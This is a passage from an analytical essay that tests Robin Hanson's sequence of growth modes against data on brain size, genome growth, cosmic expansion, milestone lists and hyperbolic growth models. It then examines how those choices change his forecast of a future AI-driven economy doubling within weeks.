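Chu then works backwards from the fossils. A modern human's brain is about 2.26 times the size of that of *Homo habilis*. With m set at 10, A has to rise from 0.22 to 0.92 to produce that change. Chu lets A rise along one straight line from ten million to 2.5 million years ago and along a steeper one from then until farming began, and the resulting brain sizes follow the fossil trend closely. The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Chu makes A rise about 15 times faster on the second line, and this assumed take-off in productivity produces the take-off in brain growth.

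The causal order also differs from Hanson's. In Chu's model, better tools make larger brains worthwhile, and larger brains then raise productivity further. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, likewise lists "seemingly cumulative culture" among the conditions for brain expansion. In that model, brains grew because their size was genetically correlated with the late development of ovarian follicles, not because selection favoured large brains directly.

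If culture helped to cause large brains, it cannot have begun only after they evolved. The two could have reinforced each other, and Püschel and colleagues consider the accelerating trend they found consistent with such feedback. In that case, it is harder to define a brain size that enabled culture, since brains were still growing long after culture had begun to matter.

Chu's equation for N* gives a way to convert brain size into population, which Hanson's table lacks. The table below shows how much the population would grow as brains went from 620 to 1,400 cm³ on the same land, for three of the values of m that Chu tries and two illustrative values of α. The last column converts the brain row into equivalent population doublings and recalculates the speed-up from it to the hunter mode.

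| m | α | Population growth | Speed-up from brains to hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2/3 | 171-fold | 24 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 31-fold | 36 |
| 10 | 2/3 | 6.2-fold | 68 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 3.4-fold | 102 |
| 50 | 2/3 | 1.3-fold | 472 |
| 50 | 1/2 | 1.2-fold | 708 |

The answer varies thirtyfold, and Chu says the value of m is unknown. Hanson's 152 is inside the range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any other proposed figure.

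None of these cases produces the 400-fold rise in hominid numbers implied by Hanson's data. With m at 10 and α at two-thirds, the remaining growth would require about 64 times as much land, or improvements that do not depend on brain size. The land outside Antarctica totals about four and a half times the area of Africa, so migration could provide that much land only if the first population occupied a small part of Africa.

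The conversion also attributes every gain from better tools to brains, and it assumes that the relation between brains and numbers in hominids held for animals without tools. Among animals in general, larger brains do not go with larger populations. Mice, for example, outnumber elephants.

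## Other ways of carrying the series back before humans

Besides brain size, Hanson has tried the expanding universe and the growth of genomes as entries above the hunters in his table. Other writers have measured nervous systems from a different starting point, or have dated major events in history instead of measuring growth.

### The expanding universe

Hanson's ten-billion-year doubling time for the distance between galaxies, from the 2004 essay that Finney reposted, gives a speed-up to brains of about 294.

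He could also have measured the volume of a region expanding with the galaxies, which grows eightfold when distances double. Volume therefore doubles every 3.3 billion years, and the speed-up falls to 98. The region's surface area doubles every five billion years, for a speed-up of 147, which happens to be close to the 152 between brains and hunters. As with body length and body mass, the factor depends on which quantity is measured, and there is no obvious reason to prefer distance, area or volume.

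The expansion has also been far from exponential. On standard cosmological figures, the last three doublings of distance took about 1.4, 3.7 and 8 billion years, and the next should take about 11. Gravity slowed the expansion for most of its history, and dark energy has sped it up again only in the last several billion years. The doubling time has lengthened with each doubling and should settle at a constant of about 12 billion years.

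Hanson allowed for part of this in 2004, but in a later IEEE Spectrum article he wrongly suggests that the universe doubled at fixed intervals from shortly after the big bang to the first animals.

His count of barely one doubling also assumes a constant doubling time, but distances have doubled about ten times since the universe became transparent to light, about 380,000 years after the big bang. About seven of those doublings came in the first billion years. An earlier starting date would add many more.

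An enabling scale is also hard to find here. The universe had to expand and cool before stars could form, but that took only a few hundred million years. Animals appeared about 13 billion years later, and their brains did not depend on how far apart the galaxies were by then.

### Genome size

Most of the history of life falls between the big bang and the first animals. Hanson left this period out of his 2004 essay because, he wrote, we know too little about non-animal life to identify its growth rates. Sharov (2006) proposed a rate in *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*.

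Alexei Sharov, a geneticist at the US National Institute on Aging, estimated the size of the part of the genome that has a function and does not repeat other parts, for five groups of organisms. He used this measure instead of the total amount of DNA because some single-celled organisms have far more DNA than humans do. The doubling times in the last column follow from his figures.

| Group | Billion years ago | Functional genome (base pairs) | Doubling time since the row above |
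|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria) | 3.5 | 500,000 | |
| Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 2.05 | 2.9 million | 570 million years |
| Worms | 1.0 | 73 million | 230 million years |
| Fish | 0.5 | 133 million | 570 million years |
| Mammals | 0.125 | 480 million | 200 million years |

A straight line through the logarithms of these sizes corresponds to 7.8-fold growth per billion years, or a doubling every 338 million years. Sharov extended the line back to a single base pair and dated it to about ten billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. He concluded that life may have begun elsewhere and reached Earth as bacterial spores.

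*Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) repeated the argument and gave the doubling time as 376 million years. That doesn't match the paper's own date for the origin of life, 9.7 billion years ago. The line takes 28.7 doublings to get from one base pair to its present level, which at 376 million years each would take 10.8 billion years. The original regression's doubling time of 338 million years gives 9.7 billion years.

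The discrepancy hardly matters for Hanson's sequence. The speed-up from genomes to brains is about 10 with one figure and 11 with the other, compared with 152 from brains to hunters.

The intervals between the points do not show a constant doubling time, even though the regression has an R² of 0.97, and the points themselves are uncertain. For the two oldest groups, Sharov used the smallest genomes known in living species. Several of these belong to parasites, which may have lost genes their ancestors had. For mammals, he assumed that 15 per cent of the genome is functional, a compromise between the 5 per cent that mouse, rat and human share and a higher estimate of 20 per cent. With 5 per cent, the doubling time between fish and mammals would be 1.4 billion years instead of 200 million.

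The journal printed its reviewers' comments with the paper, and they were severe. Eugene Koonin, of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, pointed out that all life was prokaryotic for the first 1.5 to 2 billion years, yet only one of the five data points represents prokaryotes. He saw no evidence that their largest genomes had grown during that time. He thought it more likely that complexity had grown rapidly early on, levelled off, and then grown rapidly again when eukaryotes appeared.

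Chris Adami, whose definition of complexity Sharov had adopted, called the paper "an example of how not to analyze data". He wrote that his own marathon times had been falling linearly, but that he was not foolish enough to extrapolate them to predict when he would break the speed of sound. He also thought that a major change such as the origin of multicellular organisms would probably change the growth rate, so several successive exponentials would be more reasonable than one. This resembles Hanson's account of history, but it would put two or more genome modes in the table where Hanson has one.

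Sharov answered that slower growth in prokaryotes would only push the origin of life further back. He estimated from the largest known genomes that genome size had doubled about every 756 million years in bacteria and about every 1,080 million years in archaea, another group of prokaryotes. This is a reasonable defence of an early origin, but not of one steady mode, because it allows the growth rate to have changed when eukaryotes appeared.

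Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014), in *Earth before life*, found a statistical error that bears directly on the rate. An ordinary regression assumes that the dates are exact. If they are not, random errors spread the points sideways and flatten the line. The true slope is larger than the fitted one by a factor

λ = 1 + σ_w²/σ_b²

where σ_w is the typical error in a date and σ_b is the spread of the true dates. With an error of 500 million years and a spread of 1.36 billion, λ is about 1.14. The corrected doubling time is then 297 million years, and the speed-up to brains is 8.7. The researchers also calculated the range within which a new observation should fall, and with this correction it allows life to have begun after the Earth formed. To bring the line itself down to one base pair at 4.5 billion years ago, λ would have to be about 2.7. Genomes would then have doubled every 125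 million years, for a speed-up of less than 4.

The newest version of the argument has far more data than earlier ones, though less than it seems. *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends* (Juckett 2026) uses 25,987 genome records and adds seven other features, including the number of genes, cell volume and the energy needed to build a cell. The growth rates of the eight features correspond to doubling times between 228 and 386 million years, or speed-ups by a factor of about 7 to 11.

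More than 21,000 of the records come from bacteria, however, and all the records belong to a dozen groups of organisms, each with one estimated date. Extra genomes make the estimate of typical bacterial genome size more certain, but not the date. The eight rates are also not independent, since Juckett calculated the rate for gene number from the rate for genome length, and the rate for protein binding from the rate for gene number. He calls the analysis speculative and assumes constant growth, as the simplest option, without testing it.

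These disputes leave the date of life's origin very uncertain, but they matter less for the size of the speed-up from genomes to brains. Sharov's own test of his two oldest points is consistent with doubling times from about 250 to 450 million years. Across all the estimates above for the overall rate, the speed-up is between a factor of 4 and a factor of 13.

Sharov and Gordon agree with Hanson that brains took over from genomes. On their measure, mice and humans are equally complex, so they look for the difference in the mind. They list seven later systems for handling information, from epigenetic memory (chemical marks that change how a cell uses its genes) through the brain, language and books to the internet. By their estimate, the functional complexity of humans now doubles about every 20 years. That is 19 million times faster than their rate for genomes. Spread evenly over the seven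 systems, the speed-up would be about 11 times per system, though they do not give a growth rate for each one.

### Moravec's nervous systems

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the growth of the biggest nervous systems since the Cambrian with the growth in memory of common large computers since 1940. Elsewhere, he puts the doubling time of the heaviest nervous system at about 15 million years, less than half of Hanson's estimate for almost the same quantity.

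Moravec and Hanson start from animals of very different sizes. A doubling time of 15 million years gives 33 doublings in half a billion years. Counting back that many doublings from a 5 kg brain gives a nervous system of about half a microgram, which agrees with Moravec's "fractional micrograms". Counting back Hanson's 16 doublings from a sperm whale's 8 kg brain gives a brain of about a tenth of a gram. That is some 200,000 times heavier, or nearly 18 doublings, which accounts for the whole disagreement.

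Both starting points could be right for slightly different dates. Moravec begins with worms that had a few hundred neurons, whereas a large Cambrian predator may have had a brain of about half a gram. If such predators lived 50 million years after the worms, the largest nervous system doubled 20 times in that period, or once every 2.5 million years. The next 14 doublings took about 500 million years, or about 36 million years each. The average doubling time therefore depends heavily on whether it includes the early, faster growth.

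Moravec's estimates of neuron numbers allow a closer look. The table takes his "few" and "several" as three.

| Animals | Million years ago | Neurons | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wormlike animals | 570 | 300 | |
| Earliest fish | 470 | 100,000 | 12 million years |
| Early amphibians | 370 | 3 million | 20 million years |
| Large dinosaurs | 220 | 3 billion | 15 million years |
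| Apes | 30 | 20 billion | 69 million years |
| Humans | 0 | 100 billion | 13 million years |

Over the whole table, the number of neurons doubles about 28 times, or once every 20 million years. The rate is fairly even except for one long slow stretch that covers most of the age of the dinosaurs. But the neuron counts are rough guesses, and several are based on living animals. The count for the first amphibians is that of a salamander, and Moravec assumes that the first fish had somewhat simpler nervous systems than a modern hagfish.

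Hanson's 34-million-year doubling time for brain size gives a speed-up from brains to hunters of 152. Moravec's 15 million years would give 67, and the 20 million years from the neuron counts would give about 90.

Moravec's sequence has no hunters or farmers, so he did not make that comparison. He found that computer memory grew about as much in a decade as nervous systems had in a hundred million years, so he goes from brains to machines in a single ten-million-fold speedup. Hanson's three speedups from brains to industry multiply to 5.4 million, a similar total. Moravec's version has the advantage of comparing two kinds of information capacity. He admits that matching one bit to one neuron is arbitrary, but says a different match would leave both growth rates unchanged. This is true only if capacity is proportional to the number of neurons. If it rose as the square of that number, the capacity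 of nervous systems would have grown twice as fast.

Like Hanson in 1997, Moravec treats the rise in the maximum as a passive trend. He attributes it to competitors crowding the simple end of the range while the complex end stays open.

### Lists of milestones

Other writers list the most important events from the origin of life or the universe to the computer, and observe that the gaps between events keep shrinking. This method does not measure a growing quantity. The physicist Theodore Modis condensed several such lists into 28 milestones in 2002, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists together in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

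The usual way to fit such a list is to assume that each gap is shorter than the one before by a constant factor α. The date of event number n is then

t_n = t* − T/α^n

where T is the time from the first event to t*, the date on which the gaps shrink to nothing. To find t*, one tries different end dates until the logarithm of the time remaining falls in a straight line from one event to the next. The slope of that line gives α.

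The Russian physicist Alexander Panov fitted this formula in 2005 to about twenty turning points in biological and human history. He found a factor of about 2.67 and an end date of 2004, give or take 15 years. With that factor, 19 steps take the series from four billion years before the end date to about 30 years before it. In 2018 Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change, refitted Panov's list and the one from Modis and Kurzweil. He fitted the rate of milestones with a hyperbola, as others have done for population, and got end dates of 2027 for Panov's list and 2029 for the other.

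The formula puts infinitely many milestones before t*, so it must stop holding before then. Modis himself preferred an S-shaped curve, on which the pace of change peaks at about the present and then declines. So the same sort of list can support a forecast of either runaway change or a slowdown.

The constant factor is also less meaningful than it appears, because it depends on how many events the author includes. Hanson's 2004 essay lists seven: the universe 14 billion years ago, life by four billion, growing animals at half a billion, humans at two million, farming at ten thousand, industry at two hundred and computers a few decades ago. If "a few decades" means 40 years, the time before the present shrinks by factors of 3.5, 8, 250, 200, 50 and 5 from each event to the next. Their geometric average is about 27, ten times Panov's factor. Adding one event at the logarithmic midpoint of each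 gap would lower the average to about 5.

The most serious objection is that people remember recent events better. Suppose important events have always happened at the same rate, but the chance that an author lists one is inversely proportional to its age. An event a million years old is then a thousand times less likely to be listed than one a thousand years old. But the tenfold stretch of time around a million years ago contains about a thousand times as many events as the one around a thousand years ago, so both supply the same number of entries. On average, the gaps between listed events shrink by a constant factor and the end date is the year in which the author writes, even though events have not become more frequent. An author who lists 2.3 events for each tenfold stretch will reproduce Panov's factor.

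Panov's end date came a year before his paper, as this explanation predicts. Korotayev's dates fall about a decade after his own paper, which fits less well, but a decade is very little on a list that spans billions of years. A better test would compare lists written in different centuries. If the end date moves forward with the date of writing, the acceleration comes from the authors' memory.

Kurzweil's defence was to use many lists from different sources, so that no single author's taste could produce the pattern. Pooling the lists removes individual quirks but not a bias that every author shares, and all of these authors were looking back from the same few decades.

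Hanson gives a better reply in the 2004 essay. He asks whether we overrate recent events because they concern us, and whether they are arbitrary markers from a long history of fairly continuous change. He answers that most of the events on his list separate periods with different growth rates. Fire, writing, cities, printing and electricity are missing because none of them changed the growth rate by a large factor. Anyone can check the choice of events against population and output figures, so it need not depend on which events people remember. On this account, the modes explain why milestones cluster. If each mode runs through a similar number of doublings and doubles much faster than the last, the transitions must come closer and closer together.

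This works well for farming and industry, where the growth rates come from a single series. It helps much less with the rows before humans, where Hanson had no common series from which to tell when the rate changed, so he had to choose both the quantity and the dates. That reintroduces selection, in the choice of what to measure rather than which events to list.

### How the steps change

The table shows how each choice changes a sequence that ends with industry. It uses Hanson's figures for the human modes, including his extrapolated 6.3 years for industry, and 338 million years for genomes. The average is the factor that would give the same total speed-up if every step were equal.

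| Rows placed before the hunters | Number of steps | Steps up to the hunters | Average of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | none | 188 |
| Brains | 3 | 152 | 175 |
| Brains, at Moravec's rate | 3 | 67 | 133 |
| Universe (distance), brains | 4 | 294, 152 | 200 |
| Universe (volume), brains | 4 | 98, 152 | 152 |
| Genomes, brains | 4 | 10, 152 | 86 |
| Universe (distance), genomes, brains | 5 | 30, 10, 152 | 69 |

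A milestone list in Panov's style would have about 19 steps, with the gap between events shrinking by a factor of 2.7 at each step, although this factor is a ratio of gaps rather than of doubling times.

The steps are most even in the rows that omit genomes. Hanson's 2004 sequence looked consistent partly because it went straight from galaxies to brains. Adding the three billion years of life in between splits that step into steps of about 30 and 10, both far below his range of 150 to 300.

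## Whether the steps between modes are alike

Hanson's forecast uses past transitions as a guide to the next one, which makes sense only if the transitions resemble one another. They can be compared by how much faster growth became, how many doublings each mode lasted, and how abruptly each mode gave way to the next.

### Speed-up factors

The speed-up factors in Hanson's preferred CES model, about 152, 246 and 144, are close together. The third depends on an extrapolated industrial doubling time of 6.3 years. In the model, growth does not get nine-tenths of the way from the farming rate to the industrial rate until about 2234. Hanson expected a faster mode within a century of writing, so by his forecast the industrial economy would never reach that doubling time.

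Hanson had some reason to trust the industrial doubling time, because refitting the model to data that stopped in 1900 gave almost the same figure, 6.4 years. But that fit predicted a 22-fold rise in world product between 1900 and 2000, and the actual rise was 37-fold. The sum of four exponentials, a model he likes less, predicted a 35-fold rise.

Growth since 2000 provides another test. The CES model implies that world product would grow about 2.7-fold by 2019, and the four-term model implies about 2.4-fold. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that world product doubled. Hanson's data include DeLong's extra allowance for new kinds of goods, and extending that allowance to 2019 would raise the actual growth to about 2.3-fold. The four-term model, whose steps are not alike, therefore did better on both tests.

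| Model | Brains to hunters | Hunters to farmers | Farmers to industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES, industry doubling every 6.3 years | 152 | 246 | 144 |
| CES, industry doubling every 15 years | 152 | 246 | 61 |
| CES, industry doubling every 19 years, as in 2000 to 2019 | 152 | 246 | 48 |
| Sum of four exponentials | 148 | 267 | 15, then 4 |

In the four-term model, the industrial revolution consists of two small steps, which together make growth about 57 times faster. The term between these steps has a 58-year doubling time, and whether it counts as a mode determines both the number of steps and their typical size. A commenter on Overcoming Bias made the general point that statistics can't apply here until somebody clearly defines a "mode switch".

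The published range of speed-ups began at 150 in Hanson's 2004 essay, which used industry's projected doubling time, and at 60 in IEEE Spectrum four years later, which used the observed one. A rough calculation shows how much the apparent regularity depends on such choices. Suppose each speed-up factor could have fallen anywhere between 10 and 1,000, with equal chances for equal ratios. Two factors would then be as close as 144 and 246 about 22 per cent of the time. If the brain row's 152 is included, all three factors would be that close only about 4 per cent of the time. Using industry's observed doubling time changes 144 to 61 and raises these chances to 51 and 22 per cent. The limits of 10 and 1,000 are arbitrary, but the similarity looks remarkable only with both the projected rate for industry and a brain factor that depends on the choice of unit.

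The first two factors also depend on the size of the earliest hominid population. If there were 1,000 people in two million BC, the factors are 205 and 183, which are very close. If there were 100,000, they are 91 and 411.

### Numbers of doublings

The brain mode is the outlier because it lasted about 16 doublings, compared with 8.9 for hunters, 7.6 for farmers and more than 9.2 so far for industry.

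The number of doublings counted for industry depends on the method. Hanson's table compares world product with what the earlier modes alone would have produced, which gives industry more than nine doublings by 2000. Hanson also tries counting a mode's doublings only from the date when it becomes the largest part of the economy. For industry that date is 2020, so by this method it had not completed any doublings when he wrote. The two methods give nearly the same number for farmers.

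A different measure of animal size could make the number of doublings in the earliest row similar to those in later rows, but it would also change the speed-up factor. At Hanson's rate, the largest body mass doubled 7.9 times, about as often as world product did under farming, but the speed-up from body mass to hunters is 313. The two figures must change together because their product equals the length of the mode divided by the next mode's doubling time, and neither of those depends on how one measures animals. For the brain mode the product is about 2,450, so any unit that gives nine doublings must give a speed-up of about 270.

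The same product is about 2,200 for hunters, close to the figure for the brain mode. For farmers it is about 1,090, or 460 if industry doubles every 15 years. The match between the brain and hunter modes is some evidence in Hanson's favour, but it depends on when those modes begin. He starts the brain mode where animal fossils become common and the hunter mode where his population series begins, and neither date comes from a measured change in growth rate.

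### How abruptly growth changed

The CES powers, 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry, imply transitions of very different lengths. If a transition is measured from when the growth rate has completed a tenth of its rise to when it has completed nine-tenths, the change to farming ran from about 6060 to 3650 BC, or 2.7 farming doublings. By the same measure, the change to industry runs from about AD 1806 to 2234, or 68 industrial doublings.

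IEEE Spectrum gives a simpler comparison, in which each switch took much less time than the old economy took to double. This is true of the switch to farming, which took about 1 per cent of a hunter doubling time. In the CES model, though, the switch to industry takes nearly half of a farming doubling time. Growth has been fairly steady since about 1950, which suggests that the switch had ended by then. If so, the switch was much shorter, but industry's final doubling time is about 15 years and its speed-up factor is 61 instead of 144.

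Hanson's table has no CES power for the change from brains to hunters, because the formula can't combine brain size with population. That leaves one sharp transition and one gradual one, and two are too few to show what is typical.

### Growth as one accelerating curve

The fast growth since 1800 could come from a new growth mode or from continuous acceleration, as Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out. The usual equation for continuous acceleration is

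growth rate of y = s × y^B

where y is population or world product, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before, by a factor of 2^B. With B at 1, each takes half as long. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and the curve, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a definite date.

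In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the date at 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and economic output. Roodman quotes their view that such infinities are mathematical idealisations that foreshadow a change of regime.

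Kremer's 1993 paper gave the curve an economic explanation. A larger population has more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Under Malthusian conditions, the resulting gains support more people, who have more ideas. Using population data up to 1960, Kremer estimated B at 1.22.

Hanson's two models with separate modes fit far better than his best hyperbola, with average errors under 2 per cent compared with 10 per cent. But each of those models has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has at most three, so they should fit better even if growth accelerated smoothly. Hanson attributes the main errors in the four-term model to fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so errors at neighbouring points tend to be in the same direction, whereas standard tests of fit assume independent errors.

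A sequence of similar steps also looks like a hyperbola from a distance. Suppose each mode lasts n doublings and growth then speeds up by a factor f. A hyperbola speeds up by 2^(Bn) over n doublings, so it matches the steps on average if

B = log₂ f / n

Hanson's figures give a B of 0.89 for the step from hunting to farming and 0.94 for the step from farming to industry. Cutting a hyperbola with B at about 0.9 into pieces of eight or nine doublings would produce speed-ups much like his, so similar steps are no evidence for separate modes over smooth acceleration. The step from brain growth to hunting gives only 0.45, but that could reflect the unit. If one doubling of the largest brain counted as 0.56 of a doubling in population, this step would also give 0.9.

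Growth can reach infinity in finite time under both descriptions. Roodman notes that Hanson's modes would do so if Hanson's reasoning continued through a whole cascade of revolutions.

### Roodman's model and its misses

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), added random shocks to the hyperbola. A shock in one year changes the size of the economy and so affects all later growth, so the model gives a range of possible histories instead of one curve. Roodman fitted the model to world product since 10,000 BC and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and a median date of 2047 for world product becoming infinite. Actual world product mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of simulations started in 10,000 BC.

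Roodman also used the model to predict each observation from the one before, and the errors follow a pattern. Growth was increasingly high relative to the predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fell further and further below them from 1960 onwards. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century lagged far behind the long-term trend. A jump to a new, constant growth rate would produce errors like these. However, Hanson's CES model has the same problem, because its growth is still accelerating after 2000.

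Roodman objects mainly that the sum of exponentials makes growth depend on the date instead of the state of the economy. Taken literally, it also implies that farming and industry were already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. With a doubling time of 860 years, the farming economy would then have been about 10^−692 of a person. One could avoid this by starting farming when the formula first puts its size at one person, around 23,500 BC, but the model does not explain why a mode begins.

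### The dispute over the farming era

In his 2020 review, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel examines whether growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. A hyperbola fitted to data from both sides of a single jump will give a positive B even if growth was steady before and after it. He therefore fitted the equation to population data starting in 10,000 BC and gradually added later data. B was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750, although it was significantly below 1.

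Giving longer intervals more weight made B positive for most of the period, but mainly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began. Without that interval, the result again depended on the industrial revolution. The acceleration thus appears at the same two times as Hanson's steps. Garfinkel does not rely on this result, because the data are so poor. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

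In the discussion below the review, Paul Christiano argued that removing bad data should make us less certain without favouring steps. He considered smooth acceleration with random variation the simpler starting assumption, and said three exponentials fit the better data after 1500 "terribly". Garfinkel replied that growth need not look like a sum of exponentials during a transition between kinds of economy. Crops from the Americas also raised populations in Europe and China at the start of the post-1500 period, which makes the underlying trend harder to see.

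Garfinkel's other evidence for a real change is that the industrial revolution began in Britain. China was similarly advanced and had about 30 times as many people, so a theory in which population drives innovation seems to favour China. Christiano answered that random variation in models like Roodman's is around 500 years, so a lead of a few centuries for one region would not be surprising. This is a fair defence, but it means the model explains little about when or where growth took off.

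Roodman, in the same discussion, pointed out that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, though any value above zero leads to infinity. Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but he had seen no simple set of equations that produces them. Garfinkel cited models that produce a single transition, such as those in which industry overtakes agriculture once technology is good enough. He thinks growth within each era was more likely messy, with a rough upper limit on its speed, than cleanly exponential as Hanson describes it.

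More recent work casts doubt on whether even the industrial era is exponential. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, and that the size of those amounts changed between periods in the distant past. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods. When a quantity grows by constant amounts, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. World product also depends on labour and capital, so it can still double at a steady rate for a time. But if this work is right, history could contain real breaks without exponential modes between them.

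### Testing both descriptions on the oldest figures

Roodman fitted his model with and without Deevey's three population estimates from before 10,000 BC. Including them raised B from 0.55 to 0.63 and moved the median date at which the model reaches infinity from 2047 to 2041. AI Impacts also found that the oldest estimates had little effect on its overall conclusions.

They do make the history itself look less likely. In one version fitted to the full series, an economy starting at one million BC has a 97.8 per cent chance of never taking off. When Roodman simulated 99 histories from that date, only one took off. He prefers to start at 10,000 BC, partly because he suspects that language changed how growth worked 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. He therefore concedes at least one break in the curve, at about the date where Hanson predicted none.

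The early population figures allow a more direct test, because the growth rate within the hunter mode should rise if growth was hyperbolic and stay constant if it was exponential. For each series, the table shows how long growth from the second estimate to the third should have taken, based on the time between the first two.

| Population figures | Actual time | Steady exponential | Hyperbola with B = 0.55 |
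|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's, 500,000 to 4 million people | 740,000 years | 664,000 years | 112,000 years |
| Hanson's, with Harpending's 125,000 people at 750,000 BC | 740,000 years | 1.72 million years | 353,000 years |
| Deevey's, 1 million to 3.34 million people | 275,000 years | 406,000 years | 159,000 years |

Hanson's own figures clearly favour steady growth. The other two sets fall about halfway between the predictions, so they favour neither. A hyperbola with B at about 0.24 would match Deevey's figures, but its acceleration would be much weaker than Roodman finds after 10,000 BC.

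The result for Hanson's series depends on Weiss's estimate of half a million people, in which Roodman found an apparent error. Weiss assumed 34.5 million square kilometres of inhabited land and 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives 9.65 million people. Roodman wrote to Weiss, who readily accepted that the paper probably contained a mistake. The mistake may be in the printed density, since half a million people on that much land is 0.0145 per square kilometre, close to Deevey's 0.012. But if the density is right, there were more people at 750,000 BC than at 10,000 BC, and Hanson's series no longer shows steady growth.

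The brain record can't be added to this test, but it can help show whether growth was steady. Changing the unit alters an exponential's doubling time without making it accelerate, so acceleration in brain size can't be due to the unit alone. The largest brain size seems to have grown about three times faster after the dinosaurs died out than before, which is evidence against steady exponential growth throughout the brain mode. This doesn't establish a single smooth curve from animals to economies, because brain sizes and hominid numbers have no common scale on which to measure the jump between them.

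## What the pre-human points do to the forecast of an AI growth mode

Hanson estimates the speed of the next growth mode by dividing industry's doubling time by a past speed-up factor. He estimates its date by assuming that industry will last for as many doublings as an earlier mode did. The brain row supplies one of the values he tries in each calculation. Using its values hardly changes the expected speed but moves the date by decades.

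### How fast the next mode would be

In the CES model, industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing that by each of the three past speed-up factors gives Hanson's sample doubling times for the next mode: 1.3 weeks using the step from hunting to farming, 2.1 weeks using brains to hunters, and 2.3 weeks using farming to industry. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

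Three similar values do not show how far away the next one might fall. A prediction interval does, if its assumptions hold. It is a range calculated so that a new value should land inside it a chosen share of the time, here 80 per cent. If the exponents of Hanson's speed-up factors (7.3, 7.9 and 7.2, as powers of two) are independent draws from one normal distribution (a bell curve), the interval for the next exponent is

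m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here m is the average of the past exponents, s is their standard deviation and n is how many there are. The multiplier t accounts for estimating the spread from so few values. It is 3.08 when n is 2, 1.89 when n is 3 and 1.64 when n is 4.

For the two steps within human history, m is 7.55 and s is 0.495, so the interval runs from 5.7 to 9.4. Growth would speed up by a factor of between 51 and 683, and the economy would double every 3 to 45 days. Adding the step from brains to hunters narrows the range to between 7 and 23 days. (Hanson's doubling times, without rounding the exponents, give slightly wider ranges of 3 to 51 and 7 to 25 days.)

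The brain row moves the middle of the range only from 12 days to 13, so it adds confidence without changing the estimate much. Most of that confidence comes from having a third number. Even if the third exponent had left the spread unchanged, the range would have narrowed to between 6 and 27 days, because t drops steeply when the number of values rises from two to three.

The table shows the same calculation with hominid brain growth inserted as a separate mode, which splits the step of 152 into steps of about 20 and 7.4. It also shows the result of using industry's observed doubling time of 15 years.

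| Steps used | Industry doubling every 6.3 years | Industry doubling every 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hunters to farmers, farmers to industry | 3 to 45 days | 1 day to 5 years |
| The same, with brains to hunters | 7 to 23 days | 9 days to 6.5 months |
| The same, with hominid brain growth inserted | 2 days to 2.7 years | 9 days to 6 years |

Industry's doubling time matters so much because the forecast starts from it and the last speed-up factor depends on it. IEEE Spectrum's article seems to mix the two versions. It says that an economy doubling every 15 years would speed up 60- to 250-fold and then double in "somewhere from a week to a month", but dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The published range better fits the projected 6.3 years, which gives 9 to 38 days.

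The steps are not independent either, because neighbouring steps share a doubling time. Halving the doubling time for hunters leaves the average exponent unchanged but widens the range from 7 to 23 days to 5 to 37 days.

The choice of measure for animals has a larger effect. If Hanson had used the length of the largest animal instead of the mass of its brain, the speed-up from animals to hunters would have been a factor of 938. The forecast would then range from 21 hours to 59 days, wider than the range without animals. So including animals narrows the forecast only if the chosen measure gives a speed-up similar to the later ones.

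The same method can be tested on the transition to industry. Someone in 1700 who knew the doubling times for brains, hunters and farmers could have used the two steps between them to predict that the next mode would double every 1.3 to 17 years, or every 1.5 to 14 years with rounded exponents. Industry's observed doubling time of 15 years is near the slow end of both ranges. That is a fair success for a forecast spanning a factor of ten or more, but the forecast was made in hindsight, and Hanson chose the brain measure after seeing how industry turned out.

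His other model, the sum of four exponentials, gives a much less precise forecast. Its sample doubling times are 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, with the 0.1 coming from the brain row. The three human steps alone give an 80 per cent interval from about two days to 72 years, so growth might even slow down. Adding brains narrows the interval to between about four days and 15 years, and a doubling time of 15 years would mean no speed-up. The two models fit world product almost equally well, so the precision of the CES forecast depends on Hanson's reasons for preferring the CES model.

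Hanson also has an economic account of why machines could speed up growth, but it does not directly imply a doubling time of weeks. According to IEEE Spectrum's article, building machine workers on demand could "easily double or quadruple growth rates", compared with raising and educating people. That would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between 3.75 and 7.5. The rest of the speedup would have to come from cheaper computing and faster innovation, and the article doesn't quantify either. His 2000 paper cites a growth model of his own in which doubling times might fall to a year or so, "or even much less". A doubling time of a year would fall within both ranges that include hominid brain growth, but outside both that include only animal brains.

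### When the next mode would start

For the date, Hanson assumes that a mode ends after a typical number of doublings. In the CES model, the number of doublings that industry has added to world product by year t is

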